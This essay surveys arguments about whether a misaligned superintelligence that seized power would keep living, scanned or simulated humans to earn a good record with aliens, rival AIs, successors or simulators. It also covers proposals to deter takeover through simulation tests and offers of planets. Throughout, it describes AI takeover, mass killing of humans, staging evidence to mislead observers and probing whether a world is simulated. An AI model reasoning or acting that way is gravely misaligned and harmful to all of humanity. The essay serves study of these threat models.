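# Keeping Living or Simulated Humans as Proof of an AI's Good Conduct Toward Its Creators

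## The idea that an AI might keep some humans as proof of good conduct

Several writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that an AI that took power from humanity and cared nothing about people might still keep some of them for the sake of its reputation. An alien civilisation, another AI, or whoever runs the simulation that the AI suspects it inhabits may one day want to know how it treated its creators. The AI could then present living humans, or something close to living humans, as evidence that it treated them well.

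The AI in question is a misaligned superintelligence. It far exceeds people at practically every task, and it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, without acquiring it from humans through deals that the AIs then largely honour.

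### Why indifference would probably be fatal

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, concluded that a superintelligence indifferent to people would kill them all. Plants, animals and people store energy. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that used up this energy at the start could send out its probes sooner and, because the universe is expanding, reach more galaxies before they pass out of range. The Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, but an indifferent AI could use both, and would take any source that yields more energy than collecting it uses. If it used only the Sun and surrounded it with collectors, Earth would freeze.

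Soares also gave a strategic reason: humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor to the first. For the first AI, taking people apart looks easier than watching them all indefinitely.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected to much of this in a reply to Soares, but partly because he disagreed with the essay about what would kill humans. He found a climate wrecked by very fast industrial growth a more believable cause than collectors around the Sun. Greenblatt likewise accepts that AIs with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

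The disagreement is about whether an AI would have a motive to spare people. Christiano thought sparing them would take so few resources that even a tiny preference either way would settle the matter, and put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover nearer 50 than 99 per cent. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, on average, and would cause extinction about a quarter of the time. Much of that estimate rests on 85 per cent odds that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt also allows a one-in-five chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AI may be impatient, be caught in an industrial race with other AIs, or never get round to something so minor. These estimates come from multiplying guesses in what Greenblatt calls low-effort notes, so their second digits are not reliable.

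Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the darker view in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They think the warning is right even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend and leave him paralysed. Another page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, discusses possible exceptions. The AI might store records of people or occasionally run emulations (computed copies of human minds). In the likeliest survival story they know, the AI's probes meet aliens who want to buy a copy of Earth's record and who then run the digitised humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending.

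### The argument in steps

An AI would not spare humans merely because doing so took few of its resources. Yudkowsky remarks in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. He would need some other reason, and so would the AI. The argument from reputation offers one without assuming that the AI has any goodwill.

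Some vocabulary makes it easier to state. A remnant is whatever the AI keeps of humanity after the takeover. An observer is anyone who may later judge the AI's conduct, and that could include the AI's own successors. A display is the keeping of a remnant because of what observers will conclude from it, or will pay to see done. The argument then runs:

1. After the takeover, the AI cannot rule out that an observer with the power to help or harm it will one day judge it.
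2. That observer will look at how the AI treated its creators.
3. A good verdict would be worth something to the AI, whatever its goals are.
4. A remnant costs very little next to everything the AI will control.
5. Therefore the AI has a reason to keep a remnant.

Keeping some humans as proof of good conduct is worthwhile for an AI when *p* × *d* × *V* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that an observer who would judge the AI ever looks, *d* is how much the surviving humans raise the chance of a good verdict, *V* is the value of that verdict, and *c* is the share of resources needed to keep them. Both *V* and *c* are fractions of all the resources the AI will ever control. Christiano and Greenblatt both consider values of a billionth or less for *c*, so *p* × *d* × *V* can be tiny and still exceed it. An AI could therefore find it sensible to keep the humans even if it were almost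 certain that it was alone in the universe.

The second premise is somewhat intuitive. At the moment of takeover the creators are weak, and quite possibly in the way, so how the AI treats them is good evidence of how it behaves when nobody can stop it. But the premise also assumes that the observer cares how the AI treated its creators. An alien AI that got rid of its own makers long ago may not care, or may even think better of a newcomer that did the same.

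The premises also support only a modest conclusion: the AI has a reason to keep some humans, which it must weigh against others, including Soares's worry about a second superintelligence. This reason is slight, and Greenblatt argues that slight motives could keep an AI from bulldozing humanity after a takeover but are unlikely to stop it from killing people when that helps the takeover succeed. An AI could therefore keep some humans on display and still kill billions. The five steps also don't require the surviving humans to be free, happy, or even conscious.

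The argument grew out of attempts to write to future AIs directly. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, traces two of them to 2007. Rolf Nelson publicly promised that a friendly AI, if humanity ever built one, would simulate rogue AIs and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. J. Storrs Hall opened a book with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences, because a conscience helps AIs cooperate with one another. In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed giving an AI the goal of following the lead of possible AIs elsewhere. Turchin's own message dates from 2017, and its September 2021 revision collects around forty reasons for an AI to spare its makers. It also suggests something close to a display of good conduct, in which an AI, whatever its goals, would devote a millionth of its resources to imitating a benevolent AI because another mind might be watching.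 Turchin regards the message as a last line of defence. A 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence added that kindness to humans could mark the AI as trustworthy to aliens, especially those that had themselves evolved. By November 2025 the appeal was also directed at aliens. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a radio broadcast asking any listeners to favour AIs that had treated their creators well. Other recent writing examines which theories of rational choice would lead an AI to keep its makers alive.

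### Other reasons to keep people

An AI might keep humans for reasons unrelated to its reputation, and the results could look much the same to a distant observer.

An AI might spare some humans because it is slightly kind. Christiano and Greenblatt largely have this possibility in mind, and it is the one Yudkowsky and Soares attack hardest. In a follow-up Q&A on the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky agreed that a very small amount of care would be enough to spare humanity, but argued that a small amount is as hard to instil as the full amount, just as someone must write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a faint wish to preserve humans would mix with the AI's other wishes. The AI might alter people before preserving them, much as human conservationists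 might well remove the cruellest parasites from nature if they could.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Greenblatt's notes, is that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping humans may spend nothing on them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by a slight motive he meant a real willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, which is more than a faint preference. The display argument avoids this problem whoever is right about AI minds, because an AI that keeps humans for show need not value them at all, as long as someone else will reward it for keeping them.

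Soares, replying to Christiano, granted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. This differs from keeping humans as proof of good conduct, because the buyer wants the humans themselves, or their data, and hardly cares about the seller's character. An accurate copy would be enough, and the buyer would decide what happens to it after the sale.

Research would give the AI even less reason to be gentle. Humans are evidence about what other evolved species may be like, and an AI that expects to meet such species might study humans closely, perhaps by simulating human history over and over. That research wouldn't require the humans to have long or pleasant lives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the AI simply wanted interesting company, it could build minds far more interesting to it than ours.

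Another reason to spare humans is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open. Turchin stresses that an AI that spares humanity can still kill it later, but killing it would be hard to undo. This is a good reason to wait, but only until the AI has worked out what humans are good for. Careful scans might also preserve most of the option without keeping anyone alive.

The most developed rival to this idea is ordinary trade. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Theft is its best option if it goes unpunished and its worst if humans respond with sanctions, which they will do whenever punishing the AI would hurt them less than tolerating the theft. The AI foresees this, so it buys the zinc. Humans who cannot punish the AI may be able to flee to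 a rival AI. If they cannot flee either, a patient AI still does better to leave them productive and take a share of what they produce, much as a settled autocrat lives off taxpayers. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only when humans can neither punish the AI nor flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

All of this assumes that humans make something the AI would rather get from them than produce itself. *AI rights for human safety* defends that assumption further than most people would, using comparative advantage. Even an AI that is superb at everything gives up more valuable work when it does a humble job, so it may benefit from leaving humble jobs to humans. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the theory takes every worker's continued existence for granted, whereas horses were slaughtered when their work was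 no longer worth the hay they ate. I see no way for the trade argument to survive this objection at very high levels of AI ability, unless humans keep some product that the AI cannot make with fewer resources. Keeping humans as a display avoids the objection because they need not produce anything.

An observer has a practical reason to learn which of these motives the AI had, because each suggests a different way the AI will treat the observer. A benevolent agent cares about its creators for their own sake, and would probably be gentle with other weak neighbours too. A calculating agent treats its creators well only when this serves its other goals. If it kept them for trade, this should reassure few observers except those with something to sell. If it kept them for show, it at least takes account of being judged, which is useful to an observer strong enough to keep judging it. A reckless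 agent destroys its creators without considering what observers may do, so every observer has reason to fear it.

### What an AI could keep

A remnant can take three forms: living people, stored brain scans detailed enough to rebuild or run a person's mind, or running simulations of scanned or invented human minds. The minds in running simulations may have experiences.

Suppose an AI takes over a world of 8 billion people. It keeps 10,000 of them alive in one settlement, stores scans of 1 billion others, and runs 100,000 of those scans in a simulated town. One person in 800,000 is still alive in the ordinary sense, and one scan in 10,000 is running. Almost 7 billion people are dead and have no stored scan.

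Even with the numbers fixed, people could disagree about how many the AI has killed. Greenblatt counts scanning as death unless the person consented or would accept the result on reflection, so the billion in storage might or might not count as dead. This is not extinction, because the 10,000 settlers remain. Soares would want to know how far the AI had altered them, since he does not count an improved facsimile of humanity as survival.

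Whether the AI would keep some humans as proof of good conduct depends on who might be watching and what it could gain from a good record. The answer may change if the likeliest observer is running the AI's whole world as a simulation. An AI that expects to benefit from a display must still decide how many resources to put into the settlement, the archive and the town. An observer who finds 10,000 apparently contented people must ask whether a gesture that takes so few resources can distinguish a benevolent agent from a calculating one. The observer must also consider that the AI may have staged the scene to mislead visitors about what happened to its creators. Even if the settlement is exactly what it seems, the observer would still have to judge whether the AI treated its inhabitants, and the billions who are not in it, well.

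## Who might be watching, and what a good record could earn

Under a policy its proponents call "preserve progenitors", an AI keeps its makers alive in case another civilisation later learns how it treated them. An AI that has just taken power does not know whether other advanced civilisations exist yet, where they are or how they make decisions. If it killed everyone and others found out, they might take it for an agent that destroys whatever it can, and fight it or exclude it from alliances and deals over resources. Sparing people also keeps the AI's options open until it knows more. If many AIs reason this way, sparing one's makers becomes ordinary behaviour, and an AI that had killed its own would stand out. Proponents say the policy offers humans only a conditional and perhaps temporary reprieve.

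### Aliens met later

How long the AI would wait for aliens to judge it depends on how common expanding civilisations are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate this from how early humanity seems to have appeared. Suppose life must pass *n* very improbable steps to reach our level. The chance that a planet completes them all in time *t* then grows as *t* to the power *n*. If *n* is 6, their middle value, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce life at our level. Most advanced life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the far future, so humanity looks strangely early.

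Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations expand fast, visibly change the regions they hold, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. A civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen before the universe filled up. In the model, fitted to the available data, grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. One that started from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and would end up with roughly 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

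So the verdict comes very late, at a border far from Earth. Ten thousand settlers would have to last some eight million generations to meet the aliens, while the billion stored scans would only have to stay readable. If the AI spreads at nine tenths of the speed of light for 200 million years, then, ignoring the expansion of space, the light from Earth just reaching the border left about 20 million years after the takeover. The aliens must rely on what the AI shows them for everything since then. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay, makes the general point that civilisations may be able to hold one another only to commitments they can check where their territories meet.

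Observers could also be much nearer. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without any galaxy-scale signature, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which alien territory looks only subtly different from the rest. An AI therefore cannot count on having 200 million years before anyone looks.

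Aliens could offer an AI a peaceful border, trade or a share in joint projects, or they could go to war with it. Why they would care about humans is harder to explain. The 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence appeals to aliens who themselves evolved, and also suggests that aliens may be our distant relatives, if one source seeded life on several planets. Proponents of preserving progenitors add that some aliens may have built an AI that stayed loyal to them, and that such an AI might punish a newcomer for mistreating its makers. Turchin told proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) that alien AIs would judge ours by its behaviour in earlier dealings. This last idea requires the fewest assumptions about the aliens, since they need not be fond of humans, only interested in how the newcomer treats the weak.

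Humans could try to supply the motive themselves. The radio message proposed in *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* promises that if listeners favour AIs that treated their creators well, humanity will apply the same rule to any AI the listeners build. Existing transmitters, such as those NASA uses to reach distant spacecraft, would be enough to send it. The proposal favours remote targets because the AI would have to wait longer to be sure that nobody heard. These targets include Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, from which a reply would arrive about five million years after the message was sent. A comment under the proposal adds that if the AI set out for Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed when the message was sent, the message would arrive some 280,000 years before it, giving a civilisation there time to arm itself and perhaps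 to avenge humanity.

Some commenters were not persuaded. One saw almost no chance that the warning would reach anybody during the brief stage when they could both decode it and benefit from it. Another answered that the rule about creators, unlike the warning, could be useful to listeners at any stage. A third asked repeatedly how much power and how large a receiver the scheme would need, and got no figures. The promise is also odd because humanity can keep it only by staying in control of its own AI, in which case it does not need the aliens' protection. The promise can still work if listeners reason that they might have been the ones to lose control, but that is a lot to expect from strangers. The surest effect is a modest one that the proposal itself mentions, which is that the message would enter the AI's training data and might lead it to take evolved aliens more seriously. A superintelligence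 would presumably make its own estimate of who is out there, but it could not rule out that someone has now heard the rule.

### Rival AIs on Earth

Other AIs could judge the AI much sooner, perhaps during the takeover. They could offer it trade or an alliance, or withhold both. The 2023 letter appeals to their interest in secure property. An AI that kills people and seizes what they own has broken a rule that also protects its own possessions, so other AIs may hesitate to deal with it. Leaving humans alive shows that an AI can be trusted in a market. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a reworking of the letter, raises the question of whether such arguments would make sense to minds whose concepts and values are radically unlike ours.

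*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the argument that AIs would respect human property. There may be only one dominant AI, or several AIs may build a single successor that combines their goals. Even if many AIs coexist and respect one another's property, they need not include humans. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, and AIs could likewise rob humans and deal honestly with each other without being inconsistent.

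The hen example refutes the claim about theft, but it is weaker against the broader claim about character. People draw conclusions about a man who tortures his dog, and they are justified, because humans who are cruel to animals tend to be cruel to people too. We don't know whether anything similar holds for AIs, and a designed mind could distinguish sharply between those it deals with and those it uses. A rival that thought it might soon be the weaker party would still want to know how the AI drew that distinction.

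Rivals on Earth have another drawback as an audience, which is that they are eyewitnesses. In the worked case almost 7 billion people are dead and unscanned, and a rival that saw this happen will not judge the AI by the 10,000 who live in the settlement. For this audience the AI would need to have behaved well during the takeover, when it would have to give up the most to do so. The letter's most threatening rival is an AI that shares human values and is in hiding. It would care about people directly and might punish their killer, but it would have to survive undetected under an AI that holds effectively all power.

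### The AI's own successors

Even an AI without rivals may create some. It will probably build improved versions of itself, and it will send copies to stars too far away to supervise. The 2023 letter points out that these distant copies could develop different goals and endanger the AI that sent them. If AIs in general do not destroy their makers, the AI has less to fear from its own creations. Turchin compares this to families, proto.life reports, where parents look after children who will look after children of their own.

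The example restrains a selfish successor only if each generation has a reason to respect it. The obvious reason is that a successor that doesn't spare its maker can expect the same treatment from its own successor. This works only while every generation expects a stronger one to follow. An AI that believes it is the last, or that can copy its goals without error, gains nothing from the example. Human parents rely on example partly because they cannot write their children's motives. A superintelligence probably can write its successor's, or can at least test what it has written before sending anything to another star. So although successors are the observers most certain to exist, they are the ones whose good opinion the AI has the most ways to get without keeping humans. They would also have the AI's own records, so they would know exactly why it had kept humans.

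### A cosmic host

The observers discussed so far each judge alone, but Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers whether they might share standards. The "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of simulations. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because it could come about in several independent ways. It may have norms, something like the rules that let nations cooperate, and those who follow them may fare better than those who do not.

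The host could influence how an AI behaves even in places the host cannot reach. Suppose an AI cares about what happens in a distant region that the host controls. The host can predict the AI's behaviour and arrange that region accordingly. An AI that understands this has a reason to behave as the host prefers, even though the two never communicate. Bostrom adds that one member of the host may want an agent to act well only because another member will be modelling how the agent acts. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what the norms require. Insofar as the reasons for obeying them are prudential, even an AI without morals might comply.

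None of this shows that the norms protect creators. Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's interests, but admits that we often do not know what the norms would demand of us. A rule against destroying one's makers is only a plausible guess. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists the assumptions it depends on: advanced civilisations must be rational, able to coordinate, and hold stable preferences about the cosmos at large; those preferences must give others a reason to comply; and an AI must be able to discover them. Many civilisations might fail one of these conditions. Some may care only about their own region. Others may be dormant, keeping their computing to a minimum for billions of years until a colder universe makes it more efficient. A dormant civilisation would guard its resources and ignore its neighbours' conduct.

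The same essay distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect one another to keep it, from domination, where one party is strong enough to impose whatever it likes while giving up almost nothing. A misaligned AI would obey either, but the difference matters to humans because a rule that many creators and their creations have settled on seems more likely to protect the creators than the whim of the strongest party.

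### What the AI's theory of choice would tell it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain. Its main schools disagree about what counts as a consequence of a choice, so they also disagree about which observers the AI should take into account.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best expected outcome. An AI that follows it spares humans only as long as it expects this to bring about something it wants, such as avoiding retaliation or being let into an alliance. Proponents of preserving progenitors therefore consider this the weakest case for their policy. It is stronger than they allow, because ordinary causal reasoning lets the AI plan for aliens who might arrive in 200 million years, inspect the settlement and offer a treaty. Causal reasoning does leave out every observer the AI can never affect.

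Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had performed. Sparing humans might be good news for an AI, because AIs that spare their makers may be the kind that survive contact and find partners. But killing them might also be good news, because it would suggest that the AI is a ruthless and efficient maximiser, and perhaps ruthless maximisers are the ones that win. What the theory recommends therefore depends on which kind of AI tends to prosper, and we have no cases to learn from.

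Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Two AIs that reason alike will choose alike, so each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. Under the related updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have picked before learning its own position. Proponents draw their strongest argument from these theories. They argue that an AI that spares its makers in effect chooses restraint for similar AIs elsewhere too, and that it benefits if it ever has to live among them.

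An AI does not obviously gain when a stranger's makers survive, but it does gain if the same procedure also governs how the strong treat the weak in general, and if it might some day be the weak one. Suppose an AI has a small chance of meeting a stronger AI and would then lose a thousandth of everything it owns unless the stronger one held back. A causal reasoner ignores this possible loss when it decides about humans, since its restraint does not cause the other AI's. A functional reasoner counts the loss in full for those AIs that reason as it does. If only one in ten do, the chance of such a meeting must be ten times as large to justify using the same resources. *What can we say about the cosmic host* gives similar conditions: the AI must regard its treatment of its creators as evidence about what correlated agents do elsewhere, stay uncertain enough for that evidence to matter, and care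 about what happens across the universe.

Nobody knows which theory a superintelligence would follow. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a companion essay, tested language models older than the current generation on problems where the causal and evidential theories disagree. Some of the models first read a constitution that gave 90 per cent credence to a cosmic host and urged cooperation with similar agents far away. After reading it, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 percentage points towards evidential answers, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 and GPT-5.1 moved 6. But in thirty invented moral dilemmas, almost every model put the cosmic host's preferred option last, though Gemini did not. Most of the dilemmas were run only three times, and the tests could not distinguish reasoning from imitation. The results do suggest that a model's theory of choice can shift with what it has just read, so relying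 on it for human survival would be unwise.

### How likely an observer must be

The condition that *p* × *d* × *V* exceed *c* becomes simpler if *p* stands for the whole chance that an observer turns up, checks how the AI treated its creators and rewards it because it kept them. With the reward *V* and the cost share *c* measured as before, the display pays if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

If *c* is one billionth and *V* is one thousandth, *p* must exceed one millionth. At the sizes that Hanson and colleagues predict, a thousandth of the AI's domain is between 100 and 30,000 galaxies, about what it might gain or lose in a border settlement. A billionth is between ten million and three billion stars, if a galaxy has a hundred billion, which is enormous in absolute terms. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* gives a similar fraction for leaving Earth its sunlight, 4.5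 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The AI's reason to give up these resources has to come from the expected benefit, *pV*.

Plausible guesses can put *p* as low as one in a million, because it is a product of several probabilities. Suppose the AI gives a one-in-ten chance to meeting anybody, one in a hundred to their caring about its creators, one in a hundred to their being able to check, and one in ten to their having a reward to offer and actually giving it. The product is exactly one in a million, which leaves the AI indifferent between keeping humans and not. An AI could reasonably fall on either side of that line, so we can't conclude that the display is worthwhile just because keeping humans takes few resources.

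Patience matters even more in the alien case. Even an AI that discounts the future by only a hundred-thousandth of one per cent a year would value a reward due in 200 million years at about two billionths of its face value. A prize of a thousandth of its domain would then be worth less than the remnant, even if the prize were certain. Such an AI would keep humans only for observers who might judge it soon, including rivals, hidden watchers and whoever may be running its world as a simulation.

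### Objections

Observers might not need to look at humans to judge an AI. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that AIs could inspect one another's minds for honesty, redesign themselves so that others can verify their trustworthiness, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. A settlement of 10,000 people is crude evidence by comparison. Proponents of preserving progenitors reply that an AI that lets a stranger inspect its mind reveals its abilities, its goals and any exploitable weaknesses. It cannot know whether the stranger is more advanced, or whether the mind it is shown in return is the real one. It can point to surviving humans without exposing itself in this way.

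The reply works for strangers of unequal strength, but it doesn't address the jointly built AI, which each side can check during construction without exposing its own mind to the other. If the AI is 99 per cent sure that any observer would inspect minds and ignore the remnant, the display is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting an observer who would otherwise have rewarded it exceeds one in ten thousand, rather than one in a million. That is a serious increase, but an AI could still judge that the chance is high enough.

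Observers may also be misaligned themselves. If it is hard everywhere to build an AI that shares its makers' goals, most of the powers in the universe may be AIs that got rid of their makers and would feel no sympathy for humans. Proponents reply that some civilisations may have succeeded, and that the AI cannot tell in advance which kind of observer it will meet. If one observer in a thousand cares about creators, the AI needs more than one chance in a thousand of meeting an observer who can check its record and reward it. Bostrom suggests in an appendix that if failed alignment nearly always produces AIs with the same goal, a host made up of such AIs might welcome another failure, because the newcomer would share their goal. If failures instead produce AIs with various goals that compete for resources, the host may prefer newcomers that share their makers' values, at least if those makers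 are as easily satisfied as humans seem to be. Bostrom suspects that the host would care less about a newcomer's goals than about how cooperative it is, in which case a record of restraint could still count.

Some observers might reward the opposite, which would be more damaging to the argument. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which has to account for "multiple gods wanting multiple things". Some buyers might want humans living freely under their own star. Others might want a pristine copy in storage, unspoiled by millions of years in poor conditions, and others a pleasant zoo. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as death.

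Observers who want humans kept in storage or a zoo still give the AI a reason to keep a remnant, though probably in a form that is worse for the people in it. An observer who admires ruthlessness can cancel that reason. If *q* is the chance of meeting one, and it rewards the AI as much as a kind observer would, the display is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*) × *V* exceeds *c*. With *p* at three in a million and *q* at two and a half in a million, the left side is half a billionth and the display fails, although *p* is three times the original threshold. Proponents answer that killing is irreversible, so an AI in doubt should hold off. They are right that the AI could still kill the settlers when an admirer of ruthlessness arrives, but that observer might not be impressed by so late a change.

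Finally, humans may be too minor to affect dealings between superintelligences. Governments do notice how other countries treat animals, but Australia has opposed Japanese whaling for decades while continuing to trade with Japan. If humans have the standing of whales, treating them well might earn the AI a slightly warmer reception, but nothing close to a thousandth of its domain. With *V* at one millionth, *p* must exceed one in a thousand. This objection seems the hardest to meet because it lowers both *V* and *p*. An observer that considers humans trivial will offer little reward for treating them well and is also less likely to ask how they were treated.

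### Estimates for trade and kindness

Greenblatt, one of the few to have put numbers on an AI's motives for keeping people, estimated an 85 per cent chance of at least a slight motive, from either the AI's own kindness or compensation by other parties. Asked in the comments how much each contributes, Greenblatt guessed 60 per cent trade and 40 per cent kindness, adding "Idk though". In another comment, kindness alone was given roughly even odds. After more reflection, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough to use over a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive at about 35 per cent. The chance that trade would give it reason to use that much was about 75 per cent, provided that the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. Greenblatt's original notes gave a chance of about 25 per cent that rapid industrial growth kills a high fraction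 of people. Greenblatt later raised this to perhaps 35 per cent for growth killing most people or doing something comparably bad to them.

If kindness and trade were independent, 35 and 75 per cent would give an 84 per cent chance of at least one of them, very near the original 85. The combined figure should be lower because they are not independent. Greenblatt agreed with a commenter that both depend on how naturally powerful minds come to care about weaker ones. If humans themselves, on reflection, would not give up resources to rescue other humans, that would count against both kindness in AIs and the existence of generous buyers. The conditions attached to trade lower the figure further. The commenter was far more pessimistic, giving kindness at most 25 per cent and trade less than even odds of saving people from something like death. The commenter kept the estimate for trade above one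 per cent only because of doubt about their own reasoning.

Greenblatt's 75 per cent figure concerns trade mostly with parties who want humans to survive and would spend resources to bring that about. They might meet the AI or bargain with it "acausally", with each side predicting what the other would do without any contact. The figure is not the probability that a display benefits the AI, because a display can also win something from an observer who is indifferent to humans and only wants a neighbour that keeps its agreements. Such observers may well be more common than altruists, but they would have no reason to reward the AI for the humans' comfort beyond what they learn from it about the AI.

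## When the observer may be running a simulation

An AI that would have to wait 200 million years for aliens may not care what they think of it. It could care more about whoever is running its world, if that world is a simulation. That observer might judge the AI within days of the takeover, and would have complete power over it. The AI cannot directly check whether such an observer exists.

### From Nelson's promise to a test with many levels

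Rolf Nelson meant his 2007 promise to exploit this doubt. He imagined one future in which humanity builds a friendly AI, and another in which it accidentally builds a rogue AI that will turn Earth into computer hardware to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. In the first future, the friendly AI would create a copy of the rogue one and feed it the observations the original would have had. Nelson would switch the copy off if it set out to destroy humanity, but let it finish the calculation if it relented. A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, and might spare people to be safe.

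Nelson also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have influenced a rogue AI most, and then act as though he had made that promise. Turchin points out that a rogue AI may doubt that humanity could ever have built a friendly AI, or that a friendly AI could model it accurately.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the general idea "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation could restrain its behavior because of what it supposes the simulators want, even if there are no simulators.

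Turchin adds that simulations may be nested. An AI that breaks out of one may only have reached another, whose operators watched it escape. If it doesn't know how many levels there are, it can never be sure that nobody is watching. Turchin asks anyone who tests AIs in simulations to choose the number of levels at random and make the last few about equally realistic. His minimum estimates are a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that the simulation is a test of the AI, and a 10% chance that the test concerns how it treats its creators. Together, these give a 0.5% chance that the AI is in such a test. Since imitating benevolence would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, he calculates that the expected benefit is at least 5,000 times what the AI would give up.

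This factor assumes that an AI loses something when it fails. Donald Hobson, commenting on an early draft, objected that an AI that values only what happens in the real world has nothing to lose in a simulation, so it should act as if its world were real. Turchin replied that real alien AIs might be watching too, but that is a separate argument and does not answer the objection. Nelson's example avoids the objection only because the digits of a number are the same inside a simulation as outside. To influence an AI that wants real paperclips, the simulators would have to offer it something in the real world.

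### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes such an offer. The simulators are humans, or beings much like them, in a world where alignment succeeded. They have friendly superintelligences and have spread across a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, and wait for a misaligned AI to take over. The simulations need to convince only a young AI that is just able to seize a planet and has not yet built far cleverer successors. If computer simulations were not good enough, the simulators could set aside real planets, surround them with false stars and let life evolve there.

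To pass the test, the AI must stabilise the world and prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm humans, and so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may interfere only to stop them wiping themselves out, and only as much as necessary. If the simulators confirm that this commitment will hold, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it tortures nobody. Matolcsi would offer a smaller reward for a remnant that fell short of this. If the AI harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has made this commitment, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

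If the AI's world is real, nobody appears and it is free to conquer everything beyond Earth. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to compute so much space, but by then the commitment will already be part of its mind.

Rewarding the AI with planets also avoids a problem Soares raised in discussing trade between worlds. Misaligned AIs might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or almost anything else, and humans elsewhere would struggle to guess which. Matolcsi's simulators don't have to guess, because they can watch the AI and give it raw material. Soares also argued that a sensible agent ignores threats, since giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi designed the offer not to be a threat, so an AI that refuses is, by most goals, no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

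### When sparing Earth pays

Let *s* be the chance that the AI is in one of these simulations, and suppose that its world is otherwise real. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets in a simulation and costs it one planet in reality. Refusing earns it nothing in a simulation. Sparing Earth is therefore worthwhile when

10 × *s* > 1 − *s*,

which holds if *s* is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the simulators paid a hundred planets, *s* would only have to exceed 1 in 101.

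Matolcsi expects *s* to be well above the threshold, because simulated takeovers would outnumber real ones. Turchin's minimum estimates are less favourable, with a 50 per cent chance that the world is real and a half of one per cent chance that it is a test of how the AI treats its creators. Otherwise it is a simulation with some other purpose, where Earth is worth nothing to an AI that cares only about reality. An offer of ten planets would then give the AI an average gain of a twentieth of a planet, against an average loss of half a planet. To outweigh that loss, the simulators would have to offer more than a hundred planets. They could easily do so, and Matolcsi admits that the number ten is made up.

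But counting simulations may be the wrong way to assess the offer. In comments on the proposal, Soares objects that an AI that cares about the world at large will not be influenced by how many copies of it humans run, and will instead compare what humans give up in the worlds where they succeed with what AIs give up in the worlds where humans fail. Matolcsi largely accepts this for AIs that consistently maximise expected value, but still proposes using simulations for AIs that may reason differently.

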